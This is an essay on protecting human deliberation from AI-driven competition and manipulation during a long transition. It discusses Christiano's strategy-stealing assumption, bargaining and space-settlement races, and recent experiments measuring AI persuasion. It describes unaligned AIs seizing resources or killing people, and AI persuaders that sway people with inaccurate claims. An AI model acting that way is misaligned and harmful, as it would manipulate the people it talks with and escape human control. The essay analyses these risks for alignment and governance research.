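# Protecting human deliberation from AI competition and manipulation during a long transition

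## What does human deliberation need protecting from?

AI systems may come to do most of the world's economic and military work well before people have decided what they want from it. Since about 2018 a small number of writers, mostly philosophers and AI alignment researchers, have asked how people could keep deliberating during such a period without losing out to rivals who think less, and without letting others steer their conclusions. Their proposals include separating human deliberation from AI competition, filtering messages, setting up communities with little or no AI, and restricting the channels through which people get advice from machines.

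Suppose Alice and Bob each own AI systems that trade, build factories and guard property better than either of them could. Neither has to work, so they spend their days arguing about what the wealth is for. Alice leans towards filling other star systems with happy people. Bob suspects this would be a terrible mistake, though he cannot yet say why. Both might change their minds, but in the meantime their AIs keep trading, building and acquiring weapons.

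Alice and Bob are deliberating, which means working out, alone and together, what they want and what is true, at a pace and by methods they endorse. Their machines are competing for wealth, military strength, political power and attention. This counts as competition whether people do it themselves or leave it to AI. The long transition is the period of years or generations in which deliberation and competition both continue while the large questions are still open.

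The picture makes the large assumption that the AIs are intent-aligned, meaning that each tries to do what the person it serves wants. Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the field is on course to build AI far beyond human ability with "no robust means to steer and control" its behaviour. If we grant the assumption for now, the most useful thing Alice's AI can gather for her while she is undecided is flexible influence, meaning resources and power whose use she can settle later. Savings count, as does a factory that could make many things, but a spacecraft already on its way with fixed orders does not.

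### Three ways for deliberation to go wrong

Competition can weaken human deliberation without changing anyone's mind. Suppose Alice reads her AI's plans before approving them, asks for reasons, and rejects some because she is not sure she would endorse the result. Bob approves everything at once. If they start with equal holdings, and Bob's grow at 10 per cent a year while Alice's grow at 8 because of her caution, he will own about 1.7 times as much as she does after thirty years and more than six times as much after a hundred. These rates are invented, and an economy run by AI might grow far faster and open the gap sooner. Careful thought will shape less of the future whether Alice keeps deliberating and her share of the world's resources shrinks, or she starts approving plans unread.

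Competitive pressure is probably strongest when people decide how much to delegate to AI. Someone who hands decisions to an AI as soon as it is fast enough gains an advantage over someone who waits until she has reason to trust its judgement. Competition also changes the people who compete. If they put off asking what winning is for and spend decades learning how to win, they may be rather different people by the time they return to the question.

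Manipulation directly affects the conclusions people reach. Here it means influence that works in ways the influenced person would reject if she understood them. For example, Bob might choose a claim because it frightens her, pay a friend to agree with him, or tell her true stories that together leave a false impression. A good argument may change her mind just as completely, but she would not object to learning how it did so.

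An economy run by AI gives people more reason to manipulate one another. If AI systems use Alice's fortune as she wishes, Bob can get the use of it by changing her wishes, which may be easier than outbuilding her machines or fighting them. He may do this because he sincerely believes that she is about to do something dreadful. Researchers have begun to measure how far AI systems can shift people's opinions, but part of the problem would remain even if these tools were weak, because manipulation and deliberation both happen in conversation. Alice would be safer from Bob's tricks if she stopped listening to him, but she needs his objections, because he knows things she doesn't and has thought hard about views she finds alien.

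Haste is harmful when it makes a provisional view permanent. Lock-in means making a value, belief or institution practically irreversible. Barnett and Scher count it among the catastrophic risks of AI, and give the example of a stable, global authoritarian regime. Lock-in could also happen without a tyrant. Alice might tire of the argument, conclude that she was right all along, and instruct her AI to hold to today's view and disregard any later request to reconsider. In the past, there was usually some way to reverse such decisions, because rulers died and their heirs reinterpreted what they had said. An AI that faithfully carried out its instructions for centuries could remove that possibility.

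A mistake about what is valuable could make little difference today but determine what most of the future contains. In a 2018 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, the philosopher William MacAskill compared a utilitarianism that aims to satisfy people's preferences with one that aims to give them the best conscious experiences. The two recommend much the same things at present, because people's experience generally improves when they get what they want. MacAskill finds it plausible that once technology no longer limited what we could do, the best possible world by one standard would look quite different from the best by the other. His greatest fear was a sudden leap in AI that gave very few people enormous power, because their idiosyncratic preferences might then settle the long-run future for everyone.

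Lock-in may also happen without anyone choosing it. *Quotes about the long reflection* (Aird, 2020) includes an argument by Lukas Gloor, who writes about the risks of future suffering. Gloor expects most of that suffering to come from events unexpectedly passing a point of no return. He worries much less about people who reflect carefully for years and then act on their conclusions. People who count on deciding later are assuming they will still have a say then.

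A defence against one of these dangers can worsen another. If Alice fears that Bob will talk her out of her values, she might freeze them today as a precaution, which would lock in whatever she happens to believe now. If she fears falling behind, she has a reason to think faster than she would like, perhaps by relying on an AI adviser that she does not yet have grounds to trust. Whoever controls or corrupts that adviser then gains power over her.

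### Why obedient AI is not enough

Intent alignment, in which every AI does what its owner wants, would solve only part of this problem. It would avert the disaster in which AIs compete for ends of their own and human wishes stop mattering. But Alice's AI could do what she wants without protecting her wishes from being distorted.

Suppose that Alice, so far as she has thought it through, wants to keep her resources uncommitted. Over two years, Bob's AI surrounds her with films, news and new acquaintances that all make delay seem cowardly. She comes to want immediate expansion into space and tells her AI so. Her AI tries to do what she wants, so it launches the ships. It has worked as intended, but it has committed all her resources to a desire that Bob planted.

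Her AI could instead hold to what she wanted two years ago. But then it would also overrule her when she changed her mind for good reasons, and she would be locked into her old instructions. To do better than either approach, the AI has to tell the changes of mind she would endorse from those she would not. That requires an account of good deliberation, which is one of the things people have not worked out.

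People's behaviour doesn't always show what they would want themselves to want. MacAskill jokingly imagines that he robs a convenience store every morning and spends the money on heroin. A friend who judged his desires purely by his behaviour would buy him more heroin. A real friend would consider what he would want himself to want, and MacAskill thinks nobody can work this out without doing at least a little philosophy. Wants can also be a bad guide when no manipulator has shaped them. An AI that perfectly served what society wanted a few hundred years ago would have supported slavery because, as MacAskill points out, "what society wanted" would in practice have meant what white men wanted.

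For this reason he separates three problems that people often confuse: getting an AI to do what someone wants, finding out what a whole society wants, and finding out what is actually right. Intent alignment solves the first. Someone who doubts that the third has an answer can still accept the point about Alice, because she does not need a theory of moral truth to object that Bob chose her desires for her.

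Another, simpler problem is that Alice will often have no definite preference. As AIs develop new weapons, forms of property and perhaps kinds of mind, her AI will have to ask her what to do about them, and each question will draw her back into the competition she hoped to leave to it. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who proposed decoupling human deliberation from competition, sees intent alignment as one step towards that goal, but he does not think it solves the problem of persuasion.

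### How long people might need

The longer people stay undecided, the longer they are exposed to all of this, and there are reasons to expect a long wait. Moral questions have taken a long time to settle. MacAskill observes that most people in most times have held moral beliefs that now look abominable, such as those about slavery and the subjugation of women, and he infers that people today probably make similar errors. Aristotle spent much of his life on ethics and still defended slavery. Views like his faded as people argued and as new generations grew up with other norms, and faster industrial production does little to speed up either process. Even the narrower problem of learning to build frontier AI with confidence that it will not end in catastrophe could take decades of dedicated research, according to Barnett and Scher.

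Although MacAskill is sympathetic to the idea that moral questions have true answers, he thinks it would be reckless to tell the AIs that run the economy to find out what is right and then do it. He would have them supply arguments and leave the judgement to people, or else hand it over to the AIs gradually, perhaps over a very long period. On that plan, the pace depends on how quickly people can follow the arguments and satisfy themselves that they are sound, even if an AI much cleverer than any philosopher might do a century of a university's work in an afternoon.

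Some philosophers have turned this into a programme called the long reflection, a long period in which humanity avoids irreversible choices while it works out what is valuable. Toby Ord includes it in the strategy for humanity he sets out in *The Precipice* (2020), which *What is existential security?* quotes at length. Humanity would first reach existential security, a condition in which the danger of extinction or permanent ruin is low and stays low. The long reflection would follow, and only after it would people try to achieve humanity's potential. Aird explains that during the reflection people could still do minor things, and things they were already confident were good. They would have to postpone any step that might turn out to be a major and irreversible mistake, and the usual example is settling other star systems.

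Proposed lengths for the long reflection differ by about four orders of magnitude. Ord says "centuries (or more)". *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2019) suggests perhaps tens of thousands of years. MacAskill has spoken elsewhere of ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in the Future of Life Institute interview he went as high as perhaps a million years. The economist Robin Hanson considers the whole idea spectacularly bad, and the passage he criticizes in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021) includes a figure of "thousands or millions of years" from Wei Dai, a frequent writer on these problems. Aird suspects that people should, or at least will, spend less than 10,000 years on it.

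The argument for the larger figures is that even a long delay would use little of the time humanity has. MacAskill compares humanity to a person who ought to think for a while before committing to a career. He estimates that Earth has between half a billion and a billion years left, so a million years is at most 0.2 per cent of the time available, and far less if people ever leave the planet. This shows that humanity has time for such a delay, but not that the inquiry needs a million years or would be finished by then. MacAskill also thought it very unlikely that events would follow such an orderly course.

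Christiano has a much shorter period in mind. He has imagined biological humans deliberating for ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation, and has said that even this may not be realistic. He does not think delay itself loses much. He roughly guesses that each year loses about a billionth of the future's value, so a million years would lose a tenth of one per cent. His period is shorter mostly because the circumstances differ. Ord and MacAskill have deliberation begin once humanity has made itself safe, whereas Christiano's deliberators must begin while AIs are still competing at full speed. At that stage, the nearest resources may go to whoever reaches them first, and a group that waits for its slowest thinkers can lose its influence before they have finished.

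## Can people think slowly while their AIs compete at full speed?

Alice and Bob could protect their deliberation by agreeing not to compete until they have finished it. The truce would have to cover not only fighting but also any economic development that could give one of them an advantage after it ended, such as Bob building a mine, a factory or a better chip. Christiano, who framed the choice this way in 2021, does not rule out such a pause, but he thinks it is uncertain and distant enough that people probably need a stopgap.

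His stopgap is decoupling, which means letting competition continue without letting it affect what deliberation concludes. Alice and Bob keep competing, but they make sure that who is ahead doesn't affect what either of them comes to believe or want. On this definition, a pause is the special case in which deliberation finishes before competition starts.

People can separate deliberation from competition a little without AI, by competing first and deliberating later or by leaving the deliberation to their children, but the years of competing will have changed them.

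AI could better separate deliberation from competition, because Alice wouldn't have to take part in the competition. Her AI would earn money, fight if it had to, and keep her safe. When she had a clearer idea of what she wanted, she would tell it how to use what it had gained. Once AIs are much better than people at this work, her own efforts would add very little, so she could stop thinking about competing.

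The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this idea in a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. He distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When a parent hires a guard to watch over her sleeping children, the guard does the work, the parent supplies the values, and the children are what she cares about. Carlsmith expects human labour to become hopelessly uncompetitive with AI at almost everything, but human values could still do well if AIs worked to advance them. He finds the idea of AIs bringing resources home to their owners rather alien and thinks it rests on many doubtful assumptions, though he sees something in it worth examining.

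People can think slowly while their AIs compete only if those AIs stay loyal. In the worst case, a person's best way to compete is to build an AI that seeks power for itself, and that person ends up competing with it. The future would then reflect whatever goals the most capable AIs tend to have. Christiano objects that how people should handle uncertainty and disagreement has nothing to do with which AI design makes the most money, and should not be decided by it.

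He expects political conflict over decoupling even if the AIs are loyal. A pause would make AI or military strength less valuable, so people with more of either would rather keep competing. Others would gain from a pause and push for one. Someone who only wants life or machinery from Earth to spread through the universe may want neither decoupling nor a pause, because unrestrained competition already pushes toward that outcome.

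### Can a patient owner's AI keep up?

Alice's AI has to gather power without knowing what the power is for, while competing with AIs that may know exactly what they want. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, named the belief that it can keep up. The assumption is that whatever plan an unaligned AI might follow to shape the long-run future, people with similar resources can follow a matching plan and end up with about as much flexible influence.

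If the unaligned AI wants only to make paperclips, it still needs money, energy and computers before it can make very many. Alice's AI can pursue the same resources for her by the same methods, and she can decide later what to do with whatever it gains. This is called "strategy stealing", a term from game theory for playing the strategy that the opponent could have played.

Christiano asks what would happen if an unaligned AI controlled 1 per cent of the world's resources and people controlled the other 99. If people can match the AI's methods, we might hope that, on average, at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources will be spent on things people like.

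*Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, by the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor, gives a mathematical basis for this hope. In her model, each player chooses an action and then receives a share of a fixed prize. The shares are never negative and add up to 1. They may also depend on some fact about the world, X, which the players need not know. The game is symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they also swap shares. Taylor proves that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1, can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize on average, whatever X is.

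To prove this for k = 100, suppose people make up 99 per cent of the players and the unaligned AI makes up 1 per cent. The people can split into 99 groups, each as large as the AI's side. Each group picks its actions at random, independently of the other groups, using the same probabilities as the AI. All 100 groups, including the AI's, then play the same way, so by symmetry they have equal expected shares, and the AI's is no more than a hundredth of the prize. Alice and Bob start out equal, so k is 2, and Alice can secure half on average by using the same probabilities as Bob.

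The theorem does not protect the share of people who deliberate slowly if they are in the minority. Taylor describes a game in which everyone who chose the most popular action splits the whole prize. A majority can agree on an action picked at random from a list of a hundred, while outsiders have to guess and will be right 1 per cent of the time. Even a majority may get less than its size suggests. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that coalitions just short of two thirds cannot always get more than half.

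The model also leaves out much of what makes real competition dangerous. Its prize is fixed, so nobody can destroy part of it or threaten to. Christiano imagines 99 per cent of agents wanting one thing and 1 per cent wanting another, with the minority threatening to destroy the world unless it gets half, and the majority having no matching threat to make. Taylor points out that the large coalition needs to know the small one's strategy to copy it, and that in the real world the best way to gain resources depends on where an agent is and what it already has. If Bob's AI grows rich from a lithium mine that only he owns, Alice's AI cannot simply do the same.

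Christiano replies that Alice's AI copies the rival's method of planning rather than its actions. It takes whatever method produced the rival's strategy and applies it to Alice's own position. In the comments on his essay, Wei Dai objected that the rival's planning starts from a definite goal, which Alice's AI lacks. Christiano answered that the assumption is precisely that good plans for a definite long-term goal can be turned into good plans for gaining flexible influence. At worst, an AI that understood nothing about Alice could look for a strategy that would help with many different long-term goals.

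Wei Dai was still not satisfied, and compared Alice to someone playing chess against a superhuman machine. She can see that her opponent is taking better positions and knows she should do the same, but she doesn't know which moves to make. To keep up, she has to let her own machine choose every move to win, whatever she might have preferred along the way. Christiano accepts that the AI will choose the moves. He imagines Alice giving it a broad instruction, such as to make money and keep her in control of it, rather than a narrow one, such as to start a car company.

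I think this answers the chess example only by requiring a lot of the AI. Alice cannot check for herself whether she is still in control once the contest is beyond her understanding. Christiano acknowledges this, so he wants the AI to go by what she would count as control if she could think it through. An AI that got this slightly wrong could run her affairs very well for decades before she noticed the mistake.

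### The cost of having people to protect

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may fail to align AI. Several others arise because Alice is a living person who wants to keep thinking and talking to her friends, and these would weaken decoupling even if every AI were loyal.

An AI that cares only about paperclips could kill Alice by releasing an engineered plague or ruining the ecosystems that feed her, and she could not hurt it in the same way. Christiano notes that the AI depends on complicated infrastructure of its own, which may be more or less of a liability than her biological needs. But unlike its rival, Alice's AI needs her alive, because "do what Alice wants" is a simple instruction only while she is around to be asked. In an extreme case, her AI might put her in cold storage and revive her when the danger had passed. Christiano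 thinks this is workable, though most people would hate it and it almost certainly won't be necessary. It would also stop her deliberating while she was frozen.

Alice is also vulnerable to manipulation, which she could guard against by talking to people only in very controlled settings. Christiano suspects that this would be a greater sacrifice than staying physically safe, since many people would happily live behind a wall but few would give up other people's company. She might keep some of that company if an AI checked her messages.

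Persuasion also gives some values an advantage. It may be easier to persuade people of a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than of a subtle mixture of concerns. Those who hold the simple view can then gain power by persuading others, and Alice cannot do the same if her own views are less persuasive. Christiano ranks this problem above the dangers to Alice herself because it matters before AI becomes powerful. He is glad for some arguments to change people's minds, but if a computer searched through every possible argument and found one that made people want maximum complexity, he would not conclude that they were probably right.

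People also want to spend on food, houses and holidays, which leaves them less to invest in influence over the distant future. Suppose people hold 99 per cent of resources and invest a tenth of them in future influence, while an unaligned AI holds the other 1 per cent and invests all of it. The AI then makes about 9 per cent of the total investment (1 part in 10.9), which Christiano rounds to 10 per cent. He regards this as a one-time advantage, which the majority might partly offset by taxing savers.

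Wei Dai called this too glib. He argued that people who would, on reflection, wish they had cared more about the long term will have spent much of the future's value before finding that out. Christiano shared the concern about people who do not understand or care about the long-term future, and worried especially that they might hand their resources to an unaligned AI that seemed like a good idea at the time.

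How much agreements could help depends on what the other side wants. Carlsmith describes a race to settle space in which everyone burns resources to arrive first, though all would prefer to go slower. These racers have a reason to make a deal, even if it would be hard to enforce. He contrasts them with agents he calls "locusts", which want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. A locust might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. Someone who wanted to use the galaxy would not copy the locust, and could not bargain with it either, because it values the burning itself.

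Locusts may never exist, but Carlsmith also mentions a more familiar competitor, who is much like Bob when he approved his AI's plans without reading them. If the most profitable strategy causes a great deal of suffering, Bob may follow it and gain on Alice, even though it is a mistake by his own standards and would horrify him if he stopped to think.

Christiano concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption is not really true, but is close enough that people can reason as if it were and then examine its failures one at a time. He adds that a large majority can also stop a minority from doing something harmful instead of copying it. Wei Dai thought there was not enough reason to treat the assumption as a default. Another commenter, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, expected that people with 99 per cent of resources, aligned AI and no infighting would probably keep at least 99 per cent.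 He was less clear about how the world would reach that position.

### How a small yearly cost adds up

A one-time loss differs greatly from a burden that slows growth every year, and protection could involve both. Alice might build a shelter once, but she would also have to keep the air breathable, guard against new diseases, and check that each new generation of her AI was as loyal as the last. Carlsmith notes that agents who care less whether their successors share their values can devote fewer resources to these loyalty checks.

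A simple model extends the earlier example, in which caution cost Alice 2 percentage points of growth a year, to other costs and periods. The rates are again invented, and neither Christiano nor Carlsmith proposes the model. Alice and Bob start with equal resources, which now grow continuously. Bob's grow at a rate g, and Alice's at g − d, where d is what protection costs her in growth each year. After T years, her holdings divided by his are

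e^((g − d)T) / e^(gT) = e^(−dT).

Alice's share of everything the two of them own is 1/(1 + e^(dT)). The overall growth rate g cancels out, so only the gap between their growth rates matters.

| Growth lost to protection each year | Alice's share after 10 years | After 30 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | 49% | 46% | 38% |
| 2 percentage points | 45% | 35% | 12% |
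| 10 percentage points | 27% | 5% | less than 0.01% |

If protection instead used up a tenth of Alice's resources at the start and nothing afterwards, she would keep a 47 per cent share permanently. Christiano's answer about spending fits this one-time loss but not a recurring one, which eventually erases even a large majority's lead. An unaligned AI would catch up with people who begin with 99 per cent after about 46 years if protection lowered their annual growth by 10 percentage points, and after about 230 years if it lowered it by 2.

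An economy run by AI might grow so fast that it makes more sense to measure time by how much wealth has multiplied than by years. Suppose protection lowers Alice's growth rate by a twentieth, whatever that rate is. By the time Bob's holdings have multiplied a millionfold, Alice has half as much as he does, whether this took a decade or a millennium. If protection lowers her growth rate by a fifth, she has about 6 per cent as much. A faster economy would therefore give her fewer years to think before she fell equally far behind.

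Growth cannot continue forever, so the gap between Alice and Bob would stop widening once they had claimed all the resources within reach. If Bob could not then take Alice's share, she could think for as long as she liked about how to use it. Decoupling might allow a very long deliberation after the competition for resources ends. The danger is greatest during that competition, when slow thinkers are also least likely to have agreed on anything.

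### Decisions that cannot wait

Alice cannot leave the competition entirely to her AI if it has to consult her whenever something new comes up, and competitors have good reason to surprise each other with moves nobody has considered. For example, someone who left her affairs to a loyal agent in 1990 would have given no instructions about foreign governments running disinformation campaigns on social media. One critic of Christiano's 2021 proposal expected people to be drawn into the conflict fairly quickly unless something strongly limited it.

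Christiano's closest answer comes from the earlier exchange with Wei Dai, where he says that an AI unsure of what its user wants can first build up its power to shape events, and put the question to her afterwards. This seems right for many decisions. For example, Alice's AI can buy land without knowing whether she will want a city or a forest on it, as long as it leaves the land fit for either.

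Deliberating later does not help when it matters how the resources are gained. Wei Dai suggested that the most effective strategy might involve computer programs that suffer, and that an unaligned AI might choose such a strategy because others would refuse to copy it. Christiano was not sure that this was possible, but he accepted that scruples about how to acquire resources could let an unscrupulous agent pull ahead. If the scruples were strong, he thought the strategy-stealing assumption would probably fail unless the majority agreed to crush anyone who lacked them.

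Alice may still be trying to work out whether programs can suffer. If her AI runs programs that might suffer, it may do something terrible that she can never undo. If it refuses, she may fall behind, and if it asks her, she must decide a hard question at the speed of the competition. Agreements that rule out some ways of competing would spare her some of these choices. Christiano has suggested that states could compete to be good places to live instead of fighting wars. He suggested this partly to keep the discipline that competition imposes on people who reason badly.

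### Bargaining before the result is known

Alice and Bob also have to negotiate with each other, and what each will accept depends on the balance of power between them. Suppose they begin talking when neither knows whose AI will do better. They talk at the slow pace that suits them while the competition speeds up. Before they agree on anything, it becomes obvious that Bob will end up with nearly everything. Christiano points out that both would have preferred an early promise to treat each other with respect whoever won, but Bob now has much less reason to make that promise.

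People could settle everything at the start, but a precise agreement made in a few weeks might take them far from the slow deliberation they wanted. Christiano says he has no real solution and offers only some possibilities he considers pretty weird, though he worries about this problem less than about persuasion.

One option is to agree quickly on very little. Alice and Bob might promise only to avoid news of the competition until they reach a fuller agreement, so that each keeps bargaining as someone who might lose. Or they might promise that, long after the competition ends, someone will predict in detail what they would have agreed to if they had never learned the result, and will divide the resources accordingly. The second promise lets them see who is winning, but it requires a prediction of their negotiations that both would trust.

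It is hard for Alice to stay ignorant if her AI has to consult her about new situations. If it asks whether it may give up a province to save the capital, she will have a fair idea of how things are going. The AI would have to phrase its questions so that they revealed nothing, or make more decisions alone. She would also have to trust it when it told her she didn't need to know more.

Christiano's strangest suggestion is that the winner could negotiate with a simulation of the loser, without any early promise between them. Suppose Alice wins and technology advances a great deal. She could then simulate what Bob would have done if he had won. If she does this carefully enough, she may be unable to tell whether she is the real winner or a simulated Alice whom the real Bob created to find out how generous she would have been to him. Alice and the simulated Bob could then negotiate with neither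 of them sure who holds the power. This works only if the winner chooses to run the simulation and is willing to doubt that the victory she remembers was real.

A lottery is a more ordinary way to use the same uncertainty. Christiano proposed that people who want flexible influence could pool resources now and draw lots for them later. Until the draw, they could grow wiser and bargain over how the winner should use the resources, without knowing who would win. Alice and Bob could do this only with resources they had agreed to pool, and they would need to agree before one of them was clearly ahead.

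### The race for space

The researcher Lukas Finnveden raised the most extreme version of the timing problem with Christiano. If the first to arrive can claim a star system, competitors will send ships as fast as they can, and some ships will travel so far that those aboard can never talk with people at home again. Alice and Bob then cannot deliberate together about how to use what the ships find.

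Finnveden listed some ways around this. People could pause before settling space, or finish deliberating and bargaining first. They could put a computer copy of each leader's mind aboard the ships, perhaps with copies of everyone the leader might want to consult. These copies could also try to work out what bargain people on Earth would have struck. Or the ships could leave early and obey only instructions signed with a secret code, and their owners would send those instructions once they had reached agreement. Finnveden was unsure about the last scheme because one owner might have no way to verify how another's ships would respond to a given message.

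Christiano was broadly optimistic about all of these. He thought someone could easily enough buy a part of every ship or send a trusted delegate on each. He thought it unlikely that people would end up sending instructions afterwards, but fairly painless if everything else failed. Its main drawback was that anyone who took over Alice's base at home would also take over her distant ships.

He was optimistic mainly because he expects minds running on computers, at technological maturity, to think perhaps a million times as fast as biological people. They could hold a century of conversation in less than an hour, whereas settling space would take decades or millennia. Finnveden replied that deliberation relying on biological people would be far slower, and that fast ships might leave before it had made much progress. Christiano agreed, and doubted that people would pause long enough for even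 his ten years.

Competition for resources within the solar system could end even sooner. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* considered an industrial colony in space that builds copies of itself. The colony starts at a billion kilograms and has to grow by a factor of about a hundred trillion before it can take apart Mercury. That is between 46 and 47 doublings, or about four years at one doubling a month. The commenter set aside the problem of waste heat, and nobody knows whether industry could double every month. But if something like this is possible, Alice and Bob could spend ten years talking and find that the solar system's most accessible resources had already been taken.

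War would make waiting more dangerous. If attackers in space have as good a chance as defenders, the competitors might destroy much of what they were fighting over unless they reached an agreement first. People often tell Carlsmith confidently that defenders will have the advantage, but he doesn't see how they can be so sure. Christiano thought the risk of such a war might be the most likely reason to settle things in advance, but he was more worried about destructive technologies that would require strong coordination long before anyone left the solar system.

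Christiano's best guess, which he does not think very likely to be right, is that some or many people will take years or decades to decide what to do with their share, and that agreements reached quickly before then will keep them from losing a great deal by being slow. If so, AIs or fast digital minds would probably have to negotiate on behalf of people who do not yet know what they want. He finds it hard to see how anyone could understand space settlement well enough at that stage to divide it up directly. An agreement might work better if it specified how people will decide and let them respond to what they learn.

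## How strongly can AI systems sway people now?

If an agreement gives people decades to think, others can spend those decades trying to influence them. The danger depends partly on how well AI can change people's minds. Researchers have recently tested this on thousands of people, though mostly in short conversations about taxes, voting rules or everyday dilemmas.

### AI against champion debaters

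In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with people they had selected, paid and prepared to persuade others. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which persuaders tried to sway 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, so that the researchers could subtract rating changes not caused by persuasion.

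The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and ChatGPT-4o, a model from 2024. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to elite debaters, including four former world champions. The best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift compared with control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
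| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters chose the issues that everyone argued about. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After using it, they made more factual claims, but the researchers could not detect a reliable improvement in their persuasiveness. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the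 group.

The AI seems to have won mostly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasiveness very closely.

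Inaccurate claims persuaded participants about as well as accurate ones. Participants whose partner told them more falsehoods were hardly more likely to suspect it of making things up. This matters for deciding whether such influence counts as manipulation. Alice might not mind learning that someone changed her mind by giving her 37 relevant facts, but she would mind if many of them turned out to be false and had left her feeling just as well informed as the true ones.

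In the fourth experiment, the AI competed with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. This shows that AI can influence what people do as well as what they say, but the sums were too small to show whether it could persuade someone to give up a large amount of money.

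### How much is left after ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments gave new ratings. Most had talked to a persuader about ten months earlier. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also gave participants in the charity experiment another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on giving.

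In an earlier study over a shorter period, some of the same researchers found that the effect faded more slowly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so this figure is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but it is consistent with an effect that shrinks without disappearing entirely.

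There are other reasons to doubt that AI can easily control what people think. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, cites the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier's evidence that mass persuasion usually fails, because people distrust unfamiliar sources and claims that conflict with what they already believe. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared persuasive messages from AI and people. The average difference in persuasiveness was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

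This result does not necessarily contradict the debating experiments. An average across many studies can hide what the strongest systems do in long conversations, and the debating experiments produced a tie when the AI had to write like a person. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than through a single fixed message. The sceptical evidence counts strongly against the idea that a clever paragraph can reverse anyone's opinions, but it is less relevant to an adviser that someone talks to every day.

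Even in conversation, AI faces obstacles to persuasion outside the laboratory. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that they paid participants for a quarter of an hour of attention, which most campaigns cannot do. Their human persuaders were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade. A longtime friend might be more persuasive than either the strangers or the AI.

Nobody knows how the effects of repeated conversations combine. Ten conversations would move Alice 19 points if each had a separate, lasting effect of 1.9 points, but only about 2 points if each renewed the same effect. *Talk2AI* (2026) collected repeated conversations between people and AI over four weeks, which is long for this kind of research but very short compared with a transition that might last for generations.

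### Does AI lead people where deliberation would?

A large change of opinion could be good if people have learned something. To tell good influence from bad, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared the changes produced by chatbots with those in Deliberative Polls.

The political scientist James Fishkin developed Deliberative Polling in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and resources to consider it properly. Organisers survey a random, representative sample of citizens, then give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree. The organisers then survey them again. The difference between the two surveys gives some idea of how the wider public's opinions might change under the same conditions.

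Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They asked 4,088 US participants for their views on some of these proposals before and after a chat with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of the participants discussed the policies, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers asked the models to act as discussion partners rather than argue for a side.

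About 44 per cent of those who discussed policy said the chat had changed their views. On average, their opinions moved in the same direction as they had in the polls, both on US politics and on how chatbots should behave. People who talked about travel showed no such pattern, so the link seems to come from discussing the policies, not just from using a chatbot or answering the same questions twice.

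This is somewhat reassuring, but it compares only people's final views, not how they reached them. Suppose citizens in a Deliberative Poll come to support a climate policy after questioning experts. A chatbot could win the same support by frightening people with invented figures, and it would score just as well. Hewitt and colleagues accept that the two processes may work very differently, and they advise against training models to match the polls. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) instead measured how often a model used manipulative tactics separately from how far it changed beliefs or behaviour. Alice objects to manipulation because of its tactics, so a test for it has to measure both tactics and effects.

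The chatbots also failed to bring people's opinions closer together. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican had narrowed by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the polls, but it hardly changed after the chatbot conversations. Participants' opinions overall became slightly more spread out, though not clearly more so than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear, but they did not test this explanation.

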